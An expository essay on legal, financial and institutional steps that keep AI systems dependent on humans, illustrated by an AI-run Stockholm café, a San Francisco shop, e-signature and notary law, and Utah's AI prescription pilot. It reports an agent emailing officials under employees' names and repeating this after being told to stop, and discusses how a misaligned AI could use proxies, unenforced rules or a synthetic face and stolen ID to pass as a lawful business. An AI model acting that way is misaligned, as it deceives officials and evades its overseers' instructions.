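# Legal, financial and institutional steps as the last dependence of AI systems on humans

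## What it means for AI to depend on human institutions

AI systems depend on people for permission as well as labour. At some future date, machines might do all the work of making a data centre, the building that houses the computers AI systems run on. Software would draw the plans and run the cooling, and robots would do the construction. But the landowner would still lease the site only if an officer with power to bind the tenant signed. The bank providing the loan would have to make a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the identity check that a bank or other firm must make before it serves a customer. It would ask for the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the borrower. The electricity network would require grid interconnection, a procedure that involves a study of what the new load would do, an agreement, and an approval that someone has to give. These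 people would do no physical work, and no calculation that the machines could not do, but the data centre could not operate if they refused.

No data centre yet runs without human labour. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. Imagining a data centre that needs no human labour is useful because it lets us examine separately the permissions it would still need from human institutions.

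### Permission and labour

Institutional touchpoints are steps, such as leases, loans and grid approvals, that need a human because a law, a contract or an organisation's rule requires one, even if a machine could perform them. Physical dependence is reliance on human labour for work that machines cannot yet do, such as repair, construction or mining. It ends when AI systems reach self-sufficiency, meaning they could maintain and expand their hardware and energy supply without human labour.

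In the essay *Self-sufficient AI*, written for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) tests self-sufficiency by asking whether AI systems could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The test leaves out legal, financial and institutional steps, because no one would be left to require them. AI systems could therefore pass it while every lease and bank form still needed a human name, so institutional dependence needs a separate measure.

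Touchpoints of this sort already exist in ordinary professions. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) gives the example of company accounts, which AI can draft but only a human chartered accountant can certify. Driving is another example, since India's road-traffic statute assumes a driver in effective control of the vehicle, and legal commentators read it as ruling out fully driverless cars, however well they drive. The paper groups such cases with work where people stay involved because an AI failure would do too much harm. A safeguard against AI failure can also become a touchpoint. A hospital might sensibly require a human reviewer this year because its software makes bad mistakes, but if the software stops making them and the hospital keeps its rule, the reviewer is there only because the rule requires one.

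Many steps combine practical work with formal authority. A building inspector climbs a ladder to inspect the wiring and then signs a certificate. A robot with a camera could do the inspection, but the certificate would still need an authorised person's signature. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025) encounters the same mix when scoring how much of each occupation AI could do. It uses a language model to split each task into smaller steps. Preparing a tax return, for example, becomes gathering the client's documents, computing the taxable income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising the return for submission. The last step takes little time and no arithmetic, but it requires authority, which the paper lists alongside physical presence, trust and tacit judgement as a reason a person might keep the advantage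 over a machine. The score combines all these reasons into one rating, so it cannot show how much of the human advantage comes from authority alone.

In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate 18,796 descriptions of work tasks and separately flag physical barriers and accountability barriers. A task has an accountability barrier if law, licence or liability requires a human to perform it or sign for it, and a task can have both barriers. The physical flag covers 94.1% of the work in elementary occupations such as labouring. The accountability flag covers 44.8% of the work of professionals, against 10.8% for clerks. These figures call for some caution because the flags reflect the models' judgments about licensing and liability rather than a reading of the statutes, and the task descriptions are American. Still, it is plausible that jobs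 that are physically easy for machines often require a human's signature.

### Why hours of human work mislead

Suppose a project has 10,000 steps of equal length. Machines perform all but one, which is an approval that the law reserves for a human official. The human share of the work is 0.01%, but the project delivers nothing if the official refuses.

The arithmetic behind this is multiplication. Give each step the value 1 if somebody or something completes it and 0 if not. If the value of the project were the sum of its steps, losing one would cost 0.01% of the total. For a project that needs every step, the value behaves like a product,

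V = s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀,₀₀₀,

and a single zero makes the whole thing zero. Economists call such steps weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them, and that damage to one link can be very costly.

An approval can also take up most of a project's time while being a tiny part of the work. Suppose a project has 10,000 steps, each of which would take a person one hour. Machines do 9,999 of them one after another, a thousand times faster than a person would, and finish in about ten hours. The remaining step is an official's approval, which takes one hour, but the official doesn't get to the file for six weeks, or 1,008 hours. The project therefore spends about 99% of its time waiting for a step that makes up 0.01% of the work, and faster machines would increase the share of time spent waiting.

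The example holds only if nobody else can give the approval. If a dozen banks could make the same loan, one refusal would mean some extra paperwork and a few days' delay. But if a single network operator controls the only line into the valley, its refusal stops the project. How much the project relies on a person therefore depends largely on how hard they are to bypass, with the hours they spend making almost no difference.

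A better measure is how much output would be lost if the people were removed. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that this loss is, and always has been, 100% in every major sector of the economy. Tractors have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but they would produce nothing without people to run them. By Cotra's measure, the 10,000-step project depends totally on a human while the rule is in force, because removing the official would stop it. That dependence would disappear as soon as the rule was abolished, though statistics on working hours would barely change.

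Small human shares matter for physical work too. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where robots do 99% of a job and someone has to be on the spot for the rest. Deleting a clause would end the need for the official's approval, but replacing the miner requires building a machine that can do the last 1%, and then building a great many of them. Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to get from a first fully capable humanoid robot to a hundred million or a billion cheap, reliable ones. Cotra is far more optimistic about robots, but even she describes a process of manufacturing and installation.

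### How a touchpoint can go

A person or body with authority can delegate it to software while remaining formally responsible for how it is used. For example, a manager might set the expenses system to pay any claim under fifty pounds. Nobody checks those receipts any more, but the manager is still responsible for the budget.

Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, studied the chain of reviews that a large company runs before it buys or builds software. He separates examining a proposal from making the decision binding. In his test on 300 synthetic projects, the best of three language models got 94.98% of the individual reviews right by a strict standard and completed 76.92% of the full chains without a failure. Ordinary rule-based software, given the rules and facts in tidy form, passed every review. Real proposals are messier, so the test does not settle whether companies could dismiss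 their reviewers. But it suggests that where the rules are explicit, much of what a reviewer contributes is the authority to decide, which the organisation can give to software by changing a mandate, while remaining accountable for the result.

Delegating work to software is harder when people outside the organisation have to accept what it did. A manager can easily automate expenses, but would find it harder to persuade a landlord to accept a twenty-year lease arranged by an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with tools such as email, browsers and payment services. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that it is not an agent in the legal sense of someone who can bind another person. Even when a person approves an action in a workplace chat, it remains unclear whether they had the authority to do so and whether the other side may rely on the approval.

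A touchpoint can also be met through a proxy, a person who supplies a name, identity or signature for decisions made by someone or something else. For example, someone with a good credit record might take out a phone contract for a friend who would fail the credit check. The shop follows its rule, but the check does not serve its purpose because the person it vetted is not the person who will use the phone or decide whether to pay. The shop would notice no difference if an AI system took the friend's place.

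Legal change is the most complete of the routes. A statute, regulation, waiver or emergency order can alter or abolish the requirement for a human. Where the law allows only attendants to pump petrol, drivers wait for someone to do what they could do themselves. If the legislature repeals that law, drivers can fill their own tanks the next morning, with no change to the pumps.

The routes differ in whose consent they require. Delegation requires the consent of whoever holds the authority, and legal change requires that of a legislature, a regulator or a government. A proxy arrangement requires only one person, willing or deceived, in any location the check allows.

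A requirement for human involvement can also remain in place even if nobody enforces it. For example, a website's terms may allow only human users, but a script ticks the box confirming that the user is human, and no one at the company checks. An AI system can then use the site without a human until the company starts checking.

### Two actors at the same counter

How much these legal and financial steps matter depends on who is trying to get past them. A lawful business run by AI needs institutions to recognise it. Its bank must honour its balance next year as well as today, and a court must enforce its lease if the landlord tries to evict it. A forged signature is almost useless to such a business, because the contract may fail when the business needs it. The business will seek open delegation or a change of law, and will accept delay to get either.

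A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and society did not intend and would reject. Such a system may need only the use of resources such as chips, electricity and a building. Even a lease that a court would strike down after eighteen months would give it eighteen months of computing, so proxies and unenforced rules suit it well. But it still depends on institutions as long as people can shut it off and control its bank account. It could lose everything it has gathered if exposed, so it has a reason to look like a lawful business for as long as it needs to, and a bank clerk reviewing its application may be unable to tell the difference.

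This bears on the old and comforting argument that an AI which still needs people has a reason not to turn on them. In a book extract published by Live Science, the writer Gregory Stock describes a future AI that has no need to be rid of humanity because humans are so useful. The title of a forum post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, makes a similar argument based on self-preservation (TAI stands for transformative AI). One commenter on the post expects an AI's quickest path to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations. Others doubt that being needed gives people much protection. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control while still relying on people for physical tasks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that human influence could decline as institutions stop relying on human participation.

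Anyone reassured by AI's need for humans has to say how long that need will last and how it will end. If it shrinks as factories build robots, people can watch it shrink and have some years to respond. If part of it is a need for human signatures, a vote, an order or a new company policy could end that part overnight, possibly before anyone had thought of it as a safeguard. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the adoption of AI within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, partly because the industry is not heavily regulated. That may be true of research laboratories, but it is less clearly true of the land, credit and electricity that the industry gets from banks, network operators and local governments.

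These steps differ too much for general argument to go much further. For any particular step, it helps to know who imposes it, since a firm's own rule is easier to drop than a statute. It also helps to know what the human contributes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) holds that a sign-off is more than a formality only if the signer can exercise real control, and that where the human supplies only a name, almost any proxy will do. The remaining questions are who can remove the step and how fast, whether anyone could restore it afterwards, and whether the people who tried would still be able to enforce it.

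## An AI-managed café in Stockholm and the national electronic ID

In April 2026 a small café opened in Stockholm with an AI agent as its manager. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up with two Swedish founders, set up the café as an experiment. The company gives AI agents real businesses to run and watches how they fail. It named the agent Mona and built it on Gemini, Google's language model. Human baristas made the coffee, while Mona did the desk work, which included dealing with suppliers and public offices that had not planned for a software manager.

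Mona's instructions were short, according to the Associated Press report *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (Brooks, 2026). Mona was to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details for itself and ask for any new tools it needed.

### What the café earned and lost

The published figures seem to conflict, mostly because they come from different dates. The earliest come from a 4 May post by Andon Labs. According to the summary in PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, the café took 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry renamed after it for three months. If the total includes both payments, they made up more than a quarter of it. Both buyers were probably paying for the novelty.

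A week later Brooks reported sales of more than $5,700 since opening. Less than $5,000 remained of a budget of just over $21,000, and much of the rest had gone on one-off set-up costs. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that by June a screen on the café wall showed 18,486 kronor left from a stake of 300,000 kronor (about $28,000). The screen counted from 15 March, about a month before the opening date of 18 April given by Business Today (2026).

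The starting sum in June is larger than the one in May. At the exchange rate PYMNTS used, $21,000 is about 200,000 kronor, so a top-up of 100,000 kronor would explain the difference, though neither report mentions one. The June loss fits a later Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet, *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* (פוהורילס, 2026), which reports about $38,000 of spending under Gemini and $9,000 of revenue. That is a loss of about $29,000, close to the 281,514 kronor loss shown on the screen.

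By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models ran the café. The café is still unprofitable. On most days it makes fewer than ten sales, and the fees for running the model often match or exceed the day's revenue, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, published on 12 November.

### From the lease to the payroll

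Andon Labs signed the café's lease without Mona's involvement. The company's summary in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, listed under the username of its co-founder, lukaspetersson, reads "We signed a lease". According to an AFP report in The Express Tribune (2026), Andon Labs found the premises, then gave the agent the lease and some starting capital. Mona then read the lease and listed tasks, including the landlord's approvals and the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. Because Andon Labs signed the lease, the landlord can pursue the company if the rent goes unpaid.

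Mona arranged the café's electricity itself. Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*, from the coffee trade press, reports that the agent signed a three-year contract. "Signed" can only mean that it completed the supplier's procedure, because an AI system is not a legal person, an entity that the law lets own property, contract, sue and be sued. The customer is most likely Vectorview AB, a Swedish limited company that the café's website names as its operator, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. The supplier has good reason to care which company it is, because Mona had spent nearly all its money within three months of taking on the contract.

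Swedish food businesses must register before they open. Brooks credits Mona with obtaining the food-handling permit, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a person had to step in. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked Brooks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. The operating company would presumably be held responsible first, because the registered business remains responsible for what it serves. It is harder to say who inside the company should have noticed the spoiled food, since the AI manager has never been in the kitchen.

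Mona had the least trouble with suppliers. It opened accounts with wholesalers and ordered bread every day, though often badly. Wholesalers mainly want to be paid, so a company with money in the bank can buy from them whether a human or an AI writes the emails. Even so, Mona sometimes relied on its staff's credit. Andon Labs wrote that it asked baristas to pick up supplies on their way to work and pay with their own cards.

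Mona looked most like an independent manager when hiring. It advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed, and about 30 people applied, some of them with doctorates. Mona turned down the applicants with doctorates because it was hiring for the ability to make coffee. Kajetan Grzelczak, who had four years' experience, dressed up for a Zoom interview that turned out to be voice only. He got the job, and Mona has since managed him and a second barista through Slack messages, often sent outside working hours.

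Both baristas, though, are formally employees of Andon Labs. The company therefore has to pay their wages however much is left in Mona's account, and a labour inspector would hold it responsible for following the rules. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities. If his account is right, the inspectors may have had little reason to object, since the employer was an ordinary company. The reports describe Mona choosing staff and directing their work, but not paying them.

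Most of the evidence for what Mona did alone comes from Andon Labs, and Euronews (2026) attributes its list of the agent's achievements to the company. A stricter test would include a public record of every time a person logged in, signed or made a phone call for the agent.

### BankID

Sweden has a widely used electronic ID called BankID. Banks issue it to people with a Swedish personal identity number, and the holder confirms each login or signature on a phone or computer. Running a business there requires BankID at almost every step, according to פוהורילס, and Mona has no personal identity number, so it could not get one.

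A more capable model would also have been refused a BankID, as would a skilled café manager who had moved from Canada the week before. The Canadian could eventually get the personal identity number that BankID requires, but Mona cannot get one while the system reserves them for human beings. This makes BankID a very pure example of an institutional touchpoint.

When a service required BankID, Mona could either look for another route or ask a colleague to log in. The colleague's part might take ten seconds, but someone who reads the application and agrees with it is making a decision for the company, while someone who taps "approve" without looking is only a proxy.

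Giving the agent the login permanently would save the ten seconds, but services may forbid it. Statistics Sweden, the national statistics agency, runs a data service that requires either BankID or a one-time code from a phone app. Its *Information security* page says login details are personal and users may not disclose them to anyone else. Under such a rule, a person has to be available for every login.

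Mona got a permit without BankID at least once. It wanted tables on the pavement, which in Stockholm needs a permit from the police, and the police's online service did not require BankID. According to Andon Labs' post, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, Mona attached a sketch it had generated itself, though it had never seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit.

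The police could probably do without the electronic ID because an officer still read the application. The officer checked whether the tables would fit on the pavement and caught Mona's mistake. BankID only verifies who is applying, so requiring it would have blocked the application however good the drawing was.

A permit also creates continuing duties. Under a 2021 version of the City of Stockholm's conditions for outdoor seating (Stockholms stad, 2021), the permit holder is responsible for clearing snow and treating ice for two metres around the tables. Mona could apply in July without a human identity, but a person has to clear the snow in winter, and the permit holder is accountable if nobody does.

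These two public services also differ in how easily someone could change them. Where no law requires a particular login, an office can add BankID to a web form or remove it by changing its website. Giving software its own BankID would be much harder, because the banks that issue it would have to stop tying it to a natural person. The number of services useful to an AI-run business that require BankID may therefore grow or shrink while the ID system itself stays the same.

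### Emails under other people's names

Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing office under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster. Andon Labs told the agent to stop, but it then used another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS, which cites the company's post.

The people whose names Mona used had not agreed to act as proxies. Mona did not need their cooperation because an ordinary email does not prove who wrote it. It could not have done the same with BankID, which requires the holder's device and code. The episode also shows that an instruction is a weak control. Mona had been told what not to do and found a variation, whereas a BankID login would have stopped it however hard it tried to get past.

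The order to stop is the only measure mentioned in the reports. Andon Labs could have locked the sender's name in the email system or required a person to approve messages to public offices, either of which would have been harder for the agent to ignore than a reprimand.

A faster reply would not have been enough for an alcohol licence anyway. Bodens kommun, a municipality in northern Sweden, lists the presence of a responsible manager among the things its inspectors check at places that serve alcohol. Stockholm may run its inspections differently, but a rule of that kind requires a person to be on site during opening hours, which is more demanding than a signature on a form. Brooks's account of the permits Mona secured mentions food handling and outdoor seating but not alcohol.

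### The eggs and the electronic ID

Mona's best-known mistake was to order 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the café's fresh sandwiches because the fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. The baristas put the strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, on a shelf where customers could see them.

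These are failures of competence that did not depend on any official's action. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the ordering trouble on the agent's limited context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. When an old order dropped out of the window, Mona forgot having placed it. Engineers can work on this problem by giving the agent a stock list, a better memory or a different model, and Andon Labs did change the model.

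The new one made different mistakes. Grzelczak told Nextgov/FCW that Mona had become more of a checker, asking how much of everything was left, down to the box. It still booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. By November it had stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food because some had gone to waste over the summer, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese account. The only food left on the counter was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature, and office workers who came in at lunchtime left without eating.

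In about seven months, the café went from having too much food to having almost none, while Mona's position with BankID did not change. A third model may stock the right amount of food, but it will not have a personal identity number either.

Some failures fall between the two kinds. Mona once arranged a delivery for five o'clock on a Sunday morning, and the driver had no code, no key and nowhere to leave the boxes. A more careful manager would have foreseen the problem, but a manager with a body could also have opened the door, so the failure was partly an ordinary case of physical dependence.

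### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs had started a similar experiment in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna has run a gift shop since April 2026. Luna controls the banking, bookkeeping, purchasing, prices and staff rota, and the company gave it $100,000 to start. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a report in the German retail press, a little over $60,000 was left after about five months, revenue was about $20,000, and a similar sum was owed to Anthropic for the AI model. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

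The published accounts of the shop describe no obstacle like BankID, and the United States has no equivalent national ID. Andon Labs had already dealt with the main entry requirements by signing a three-year lease and putting money in a bank account, which somebody had to open in a form the bank would accept. According to etailment, the company later intervened several times over employment law because Luna did not reliably follow the rules unless the employees watched out for themselves.

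Luna let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning, but in August it was in the news for dismissing a worker by message. Andon Labs is the formal employer there too, so the dismissal was legally the company's act, and it took effect because the company let Luna's decision stand.

The shop's budget suggests that Andon Labs supplies money as well as its name. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, and the AI model cost about $20,000, for a total of about $57,500. If the shop's revenue went into the same account, Luna spent about $60,000, which would leave about $2,500 for stock and two full-time employees in San Francisco. That is far too little, so Andon Labs must be paying some of these bills from other funds.

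### Two objections

Willison thinks experiments like this are unethical because they take time from people who never agreed to take part. His examples are the police officer who had to deal with the invented sketch and the suppliers who received several emails headed "EMERGENCY" whenever Mona tried to undo an order. He thinks a human should approve any outgoing action that affects other people.

Andon Labs replies that the café is a controlled experiment, meant to reveal failures before autonomous agents operate without oversight. Hanna Petersson also told Brooks that the company wanted to find out what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people and runs a business. This reply has some force, since officials would want to know early about failures like the impersonation. But it defends the experiment's value, while Willison's complaint was about consent. The baristas at least knew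 from the first line of the advertisement that they were applying to work for an AI. A supplier can charge for the nuisance or close the account. The permit officer has neither protection and probably has to handle whatever comes in.

Under his remedy, a person would approve every email, so Andon Labs would learn less about what Mona does alone. Requiring approval only for messages to public offices would be a reasonable compromise, and would probably have prevented the second impersonation.

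The other objection is that the café's independence is partly nominal. Andon Labs holds the lease, employs the staff and put up the money. An employee who lives nearby handles the till system and the technical side, though she rarely comes in. On this view, Mona is office software that belongs to a conventional company.

Petersson's claim is narrower than the headlines. He says there are zero human "decision-makers", which allows for human workers and a company behind them. Andon Labs also presents the formal employment as a deliberate protection, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. Both points are fair. Mona did choose the baristas, the menu and the suppliers, and it would be wrong to call those choices human just because there was a company behind them.

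On the question of dependence, however, the objection is largely right. Andon Labs delegated the management of the café but kept the owner's legal position. It could take back the management in an afternoon by revoking Mona's access to the bank account and email. Mona had no comparable power over Andon Labs. If the company left, Mona would still have its supplier list, but it would need someone else to be the tenant, employ the baristas and hold the permits.

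## Signatures on contracts, notarized documents and prescriptions

Most of Mona's orders for bread, eggs and napkins were contracts, and no person had to sign them. Software was making such contracts long before AI agents existed, and legislators passed laws allowing it a generation ago. They have been slower to drop the requirement for a human signature on notarized documents and prescriptions.

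### Contracts that software concludes

In the United States, the main rule is section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for states to adopt. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer, every state has adopted it except New York, which has its own law on electronic signatures. Section 14 deals with "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each action. Under Minnesota's version, the statute *Automated Transactions*, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. A program can also form a contract with a human, such as a shopper who clicks a button knowing it will complete the sale.

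Suppose a hospital's stock system orders gloves whenever fewer than 200 boxes remain. One night it sends an order, and the supplier's system accepts it and confirms a price. The hospital must now pay for the gloves and the supplier must deliver them, even though the managers on both sides were asleep.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a matching provision. Nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The software vendor TinyFish, which quotes the provision, points out that the Act never explains what makes a program's action attributable. The Act's definitions, which the legal website OpenJurist reproduces, help a little. An electronic signature has to come from a person who intends to sign, and "person" includes companies and individuals but not software.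 The hospital's intention therefore has to come from its earlier decision to start using the stock system.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has since written a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to adopt. It covers contracts made with the help of AI or between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). The UN General Assembly passed its resolution, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), without a vote on 4 December that year. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out. It has legal force only in countries that enact it.

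These rules removed the need for a human to read and approve each contract, but they still require a legal person, usually a company, to owe the money. If the stock system ordered 200,000 boxes by mistake, the hospital could not escape the contract just because no human had approved the order. It would have to rely on ordinary contract law, which may release a buyer whose mistake was obvious to the seller.

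Under the European Union's 2014 regulation on electronic identification and trust services (eIDAS), only a natural person can create an electronic signature. A company can instead use an electronic seal, which shows that a document came from the company and has not been altered since. A qualified signature, the most secure type, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, while a qualified seal only creates a presumption that the document came from the company and is intact.

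This makes little difference for most business, because most contracts in Europe need no signature. A company's software can seal ten thousand invoices overnight. But some documents need a signature. In Germany, for example, the end date in a fixed-term employment contract is generally valid only if the parties sign by hand or with a qualified electronic signature. An AI manager in Berlin could choose a barista and draft the contract, but a person would still have to sign it for the employer. The regulation also calls for signers to keep control of the means of signing, so an employee who gave an AI agent a permanent login would undermine the signature's purpose, much as with BankID in Stockholm.

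### Notaries in spring 2020

An American notary public is someone a state has commissioned to witness signatures, often a bank clerk or a paralegal with a few hours of training. People need one for property deeds, powers of attorney and sworn statements. The notary checks the signer's ID, confirms the signature is theirs and looks for signs of confusion or pressure, but does not judge whether the document is true or fair. These checks depend on the notary paying attention, and they do not happen when a notary stamps papers without seeing anyone sign them, as some did with foreclosure papers in the US mortgage crisis.

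Section 11 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* let notaries use electronic signatures, but the signer still had to appear before them. In 2012 Virginia became the first state to let notaries work by video. By early 2020 roughly two dozen states had passed similar laws, although several were not yet in force.

Then the pandemic made it dangerous to meet a notary in person. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, declared a state of emergency on 7 March 2020, and on 19 March he issued Executive Order 202.7, which allowed any notarial act to be performed by video. The signer had to show photo identification during the call, talk to the notary directly, confirm that they were in New York State and send a copy of the signed document the same day. The governors of Connecticut and Illinois followed with orders on 23 March and 26 March. By the summer, all but a few states allowed some form of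 video notarization under an emergency order, a hurried statute or an existing law.

All of these arrangements still required a notary. The governors waived only the requirement that signer and notary be in the same room. They could act quickly because Virginia and other states had already worked out how to notarize documents by video, and because emergency powers let them suspend a rule without waiting for the legislature.

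Those powers were temporary. New York's order lapsed in June 2021 with the state of emergency, and the old requirement returned without a vote. The legislature later restored remote notarization by statute, and the permanent system took effect on 31 January 2023, almost three years after the order. Connecticut's order also lapsed in 2021. Its permanent law, in force since October 2023, excludes wills and property closings, which are among the documents people most often want notarized. More than forty states now have permanent laws of some kind.

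California's governor never waived the requirement to appear before a notary in person, and a 2023 law gives the state until about 2030 to let its own notaries work online. But California accepts documents notarized under another state's law, so a Californian could use an online notary in Virginia.

The permanent laws also moved part of the notary's work to software. When the notary does not know the signer, most of these laws require extra identity checks, which commonly include a program that examines the identity document and a quiz based on the signer's financial and public records. The notary still watches the signing and is responsible for it, but relies on the software to identify the person on the screen. A misaligned AI would have needed a human proxy to appear in a notary's office, but it could join a video call itself, perhaps with a synthetic face and a stolen identity document.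 The notary would need good tools to detect the deception.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a New York start-up, offers medical advice from an AI chatbot and video visits with human doctors. In January 2026, Utah announced that the company's AI would renew certain prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the programme as the first in the country with state approval to let an AI system legally take part in such decisions.

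A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity through an outside verification company, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the photograph against a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If it finds no problem, it recommends renewing the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It sends difficult cases to a doctor, and is not allowed to change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance. The fee at launch was $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

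In 2024 Utah's legislature passed SB 149, which created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it run a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited programme in which selected firms operate under relaxed rules and official supervision. The office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed a twelve-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. Under its terms, published by the office as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI may authorise prescription renewals and the division will not take action against the company for unlawful conduct in doing so. Utah did not give the AI a medical licence or change the statutes that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, so any other company that copied Doctronic without an agreement would risk prosecution.

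Under the agreement, the division will also not discipline a doctor who serves only as the "named prescriber" for a renewal, relying on the AI and having no direct contact with the patient. This is close to an officially approved proxy. Pharmacies and their computer systems expect a prescriber's name, and the agreement lets a doctor supply one without making the decision. Unlike an ordinary proxy arrangement, this one is open, because Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, and pharmacists can see which renewals came from it.

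The state gave up less than its announcement might suggest. Patients can still sue Doctronic if the AI harms them, and the company must cover any claims against the state agencies that arise from its work. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic's malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (Holland & Knight, 2026) stresses that Utah's agreements of this kind shield companies only from state enforcement and do not change federal law or the professional standard of care.

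### Which drugs, and when the doctor steps back

The original list of drugs has 192 entries. Some raise little concern, such as vitamin E, melatonin and fluoride for teeth. Others are antidepressants, diabetes drugs and several blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, gave the blood thinner example in AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). He often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months, so an old prescription is poor evidence that the drug is still right. The state has since removed a drug for irregular heartbeats, probably flecainide, the only one on the list given for arrhythmia alone. AP reports that the state removed several drugs, but slides the state prepared for the board mention one.

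Under the agreement, doctors step back in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals directly and a doctor reviews them afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The signed text sets the first threshold in patients, although early press reports gave it as 250 prescriptions for each class of drug, which would have kept doctors involved for much longer.

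Doctors have stayed involved longer than one would expect from those numbers. About seven months into the pilot, company co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that doctors were still involved, while the AI did "all the work". In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal, although news reports in January had described a system that renewed prescriptions without a physician. By October the state had also made safety a condition for moving on, so reaching 250 patients would not be enough.

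### What the evidence can support

Before the pilot, Doctronic offered the state a study by its own scientists of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. No outside experts had reviewed the paper, and it had little to do with renewals. A patient who has taken a blood thinner for three years needs a doctor to notice what has changed, rather than diagnose a new problem like a sore throat. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

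In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Origo adds that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They thought 69% of the referrals were justified and the rest too cautious. For every hundred requests, then, doctors disagreed with about six recommended renewals and considered about nine referrals unnecessary.

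The six matter more because, in the later phases, a doctor will no longer review renewals first. If the rates stayed the same, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 renewals, and a doctor would dispute about 65 of them. A random check of 5 to 10% of renewals would find three to seven of those, after the patients had received their pills.

Some of the 65 would be cases on which two careful doctors would differ, since the state's slides report that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after launch, reports no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". It also acknowledges that officials had no robust evidence of benefit yet, and that outside testers had found weaknesses when users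 deliberately tried to trick the system.

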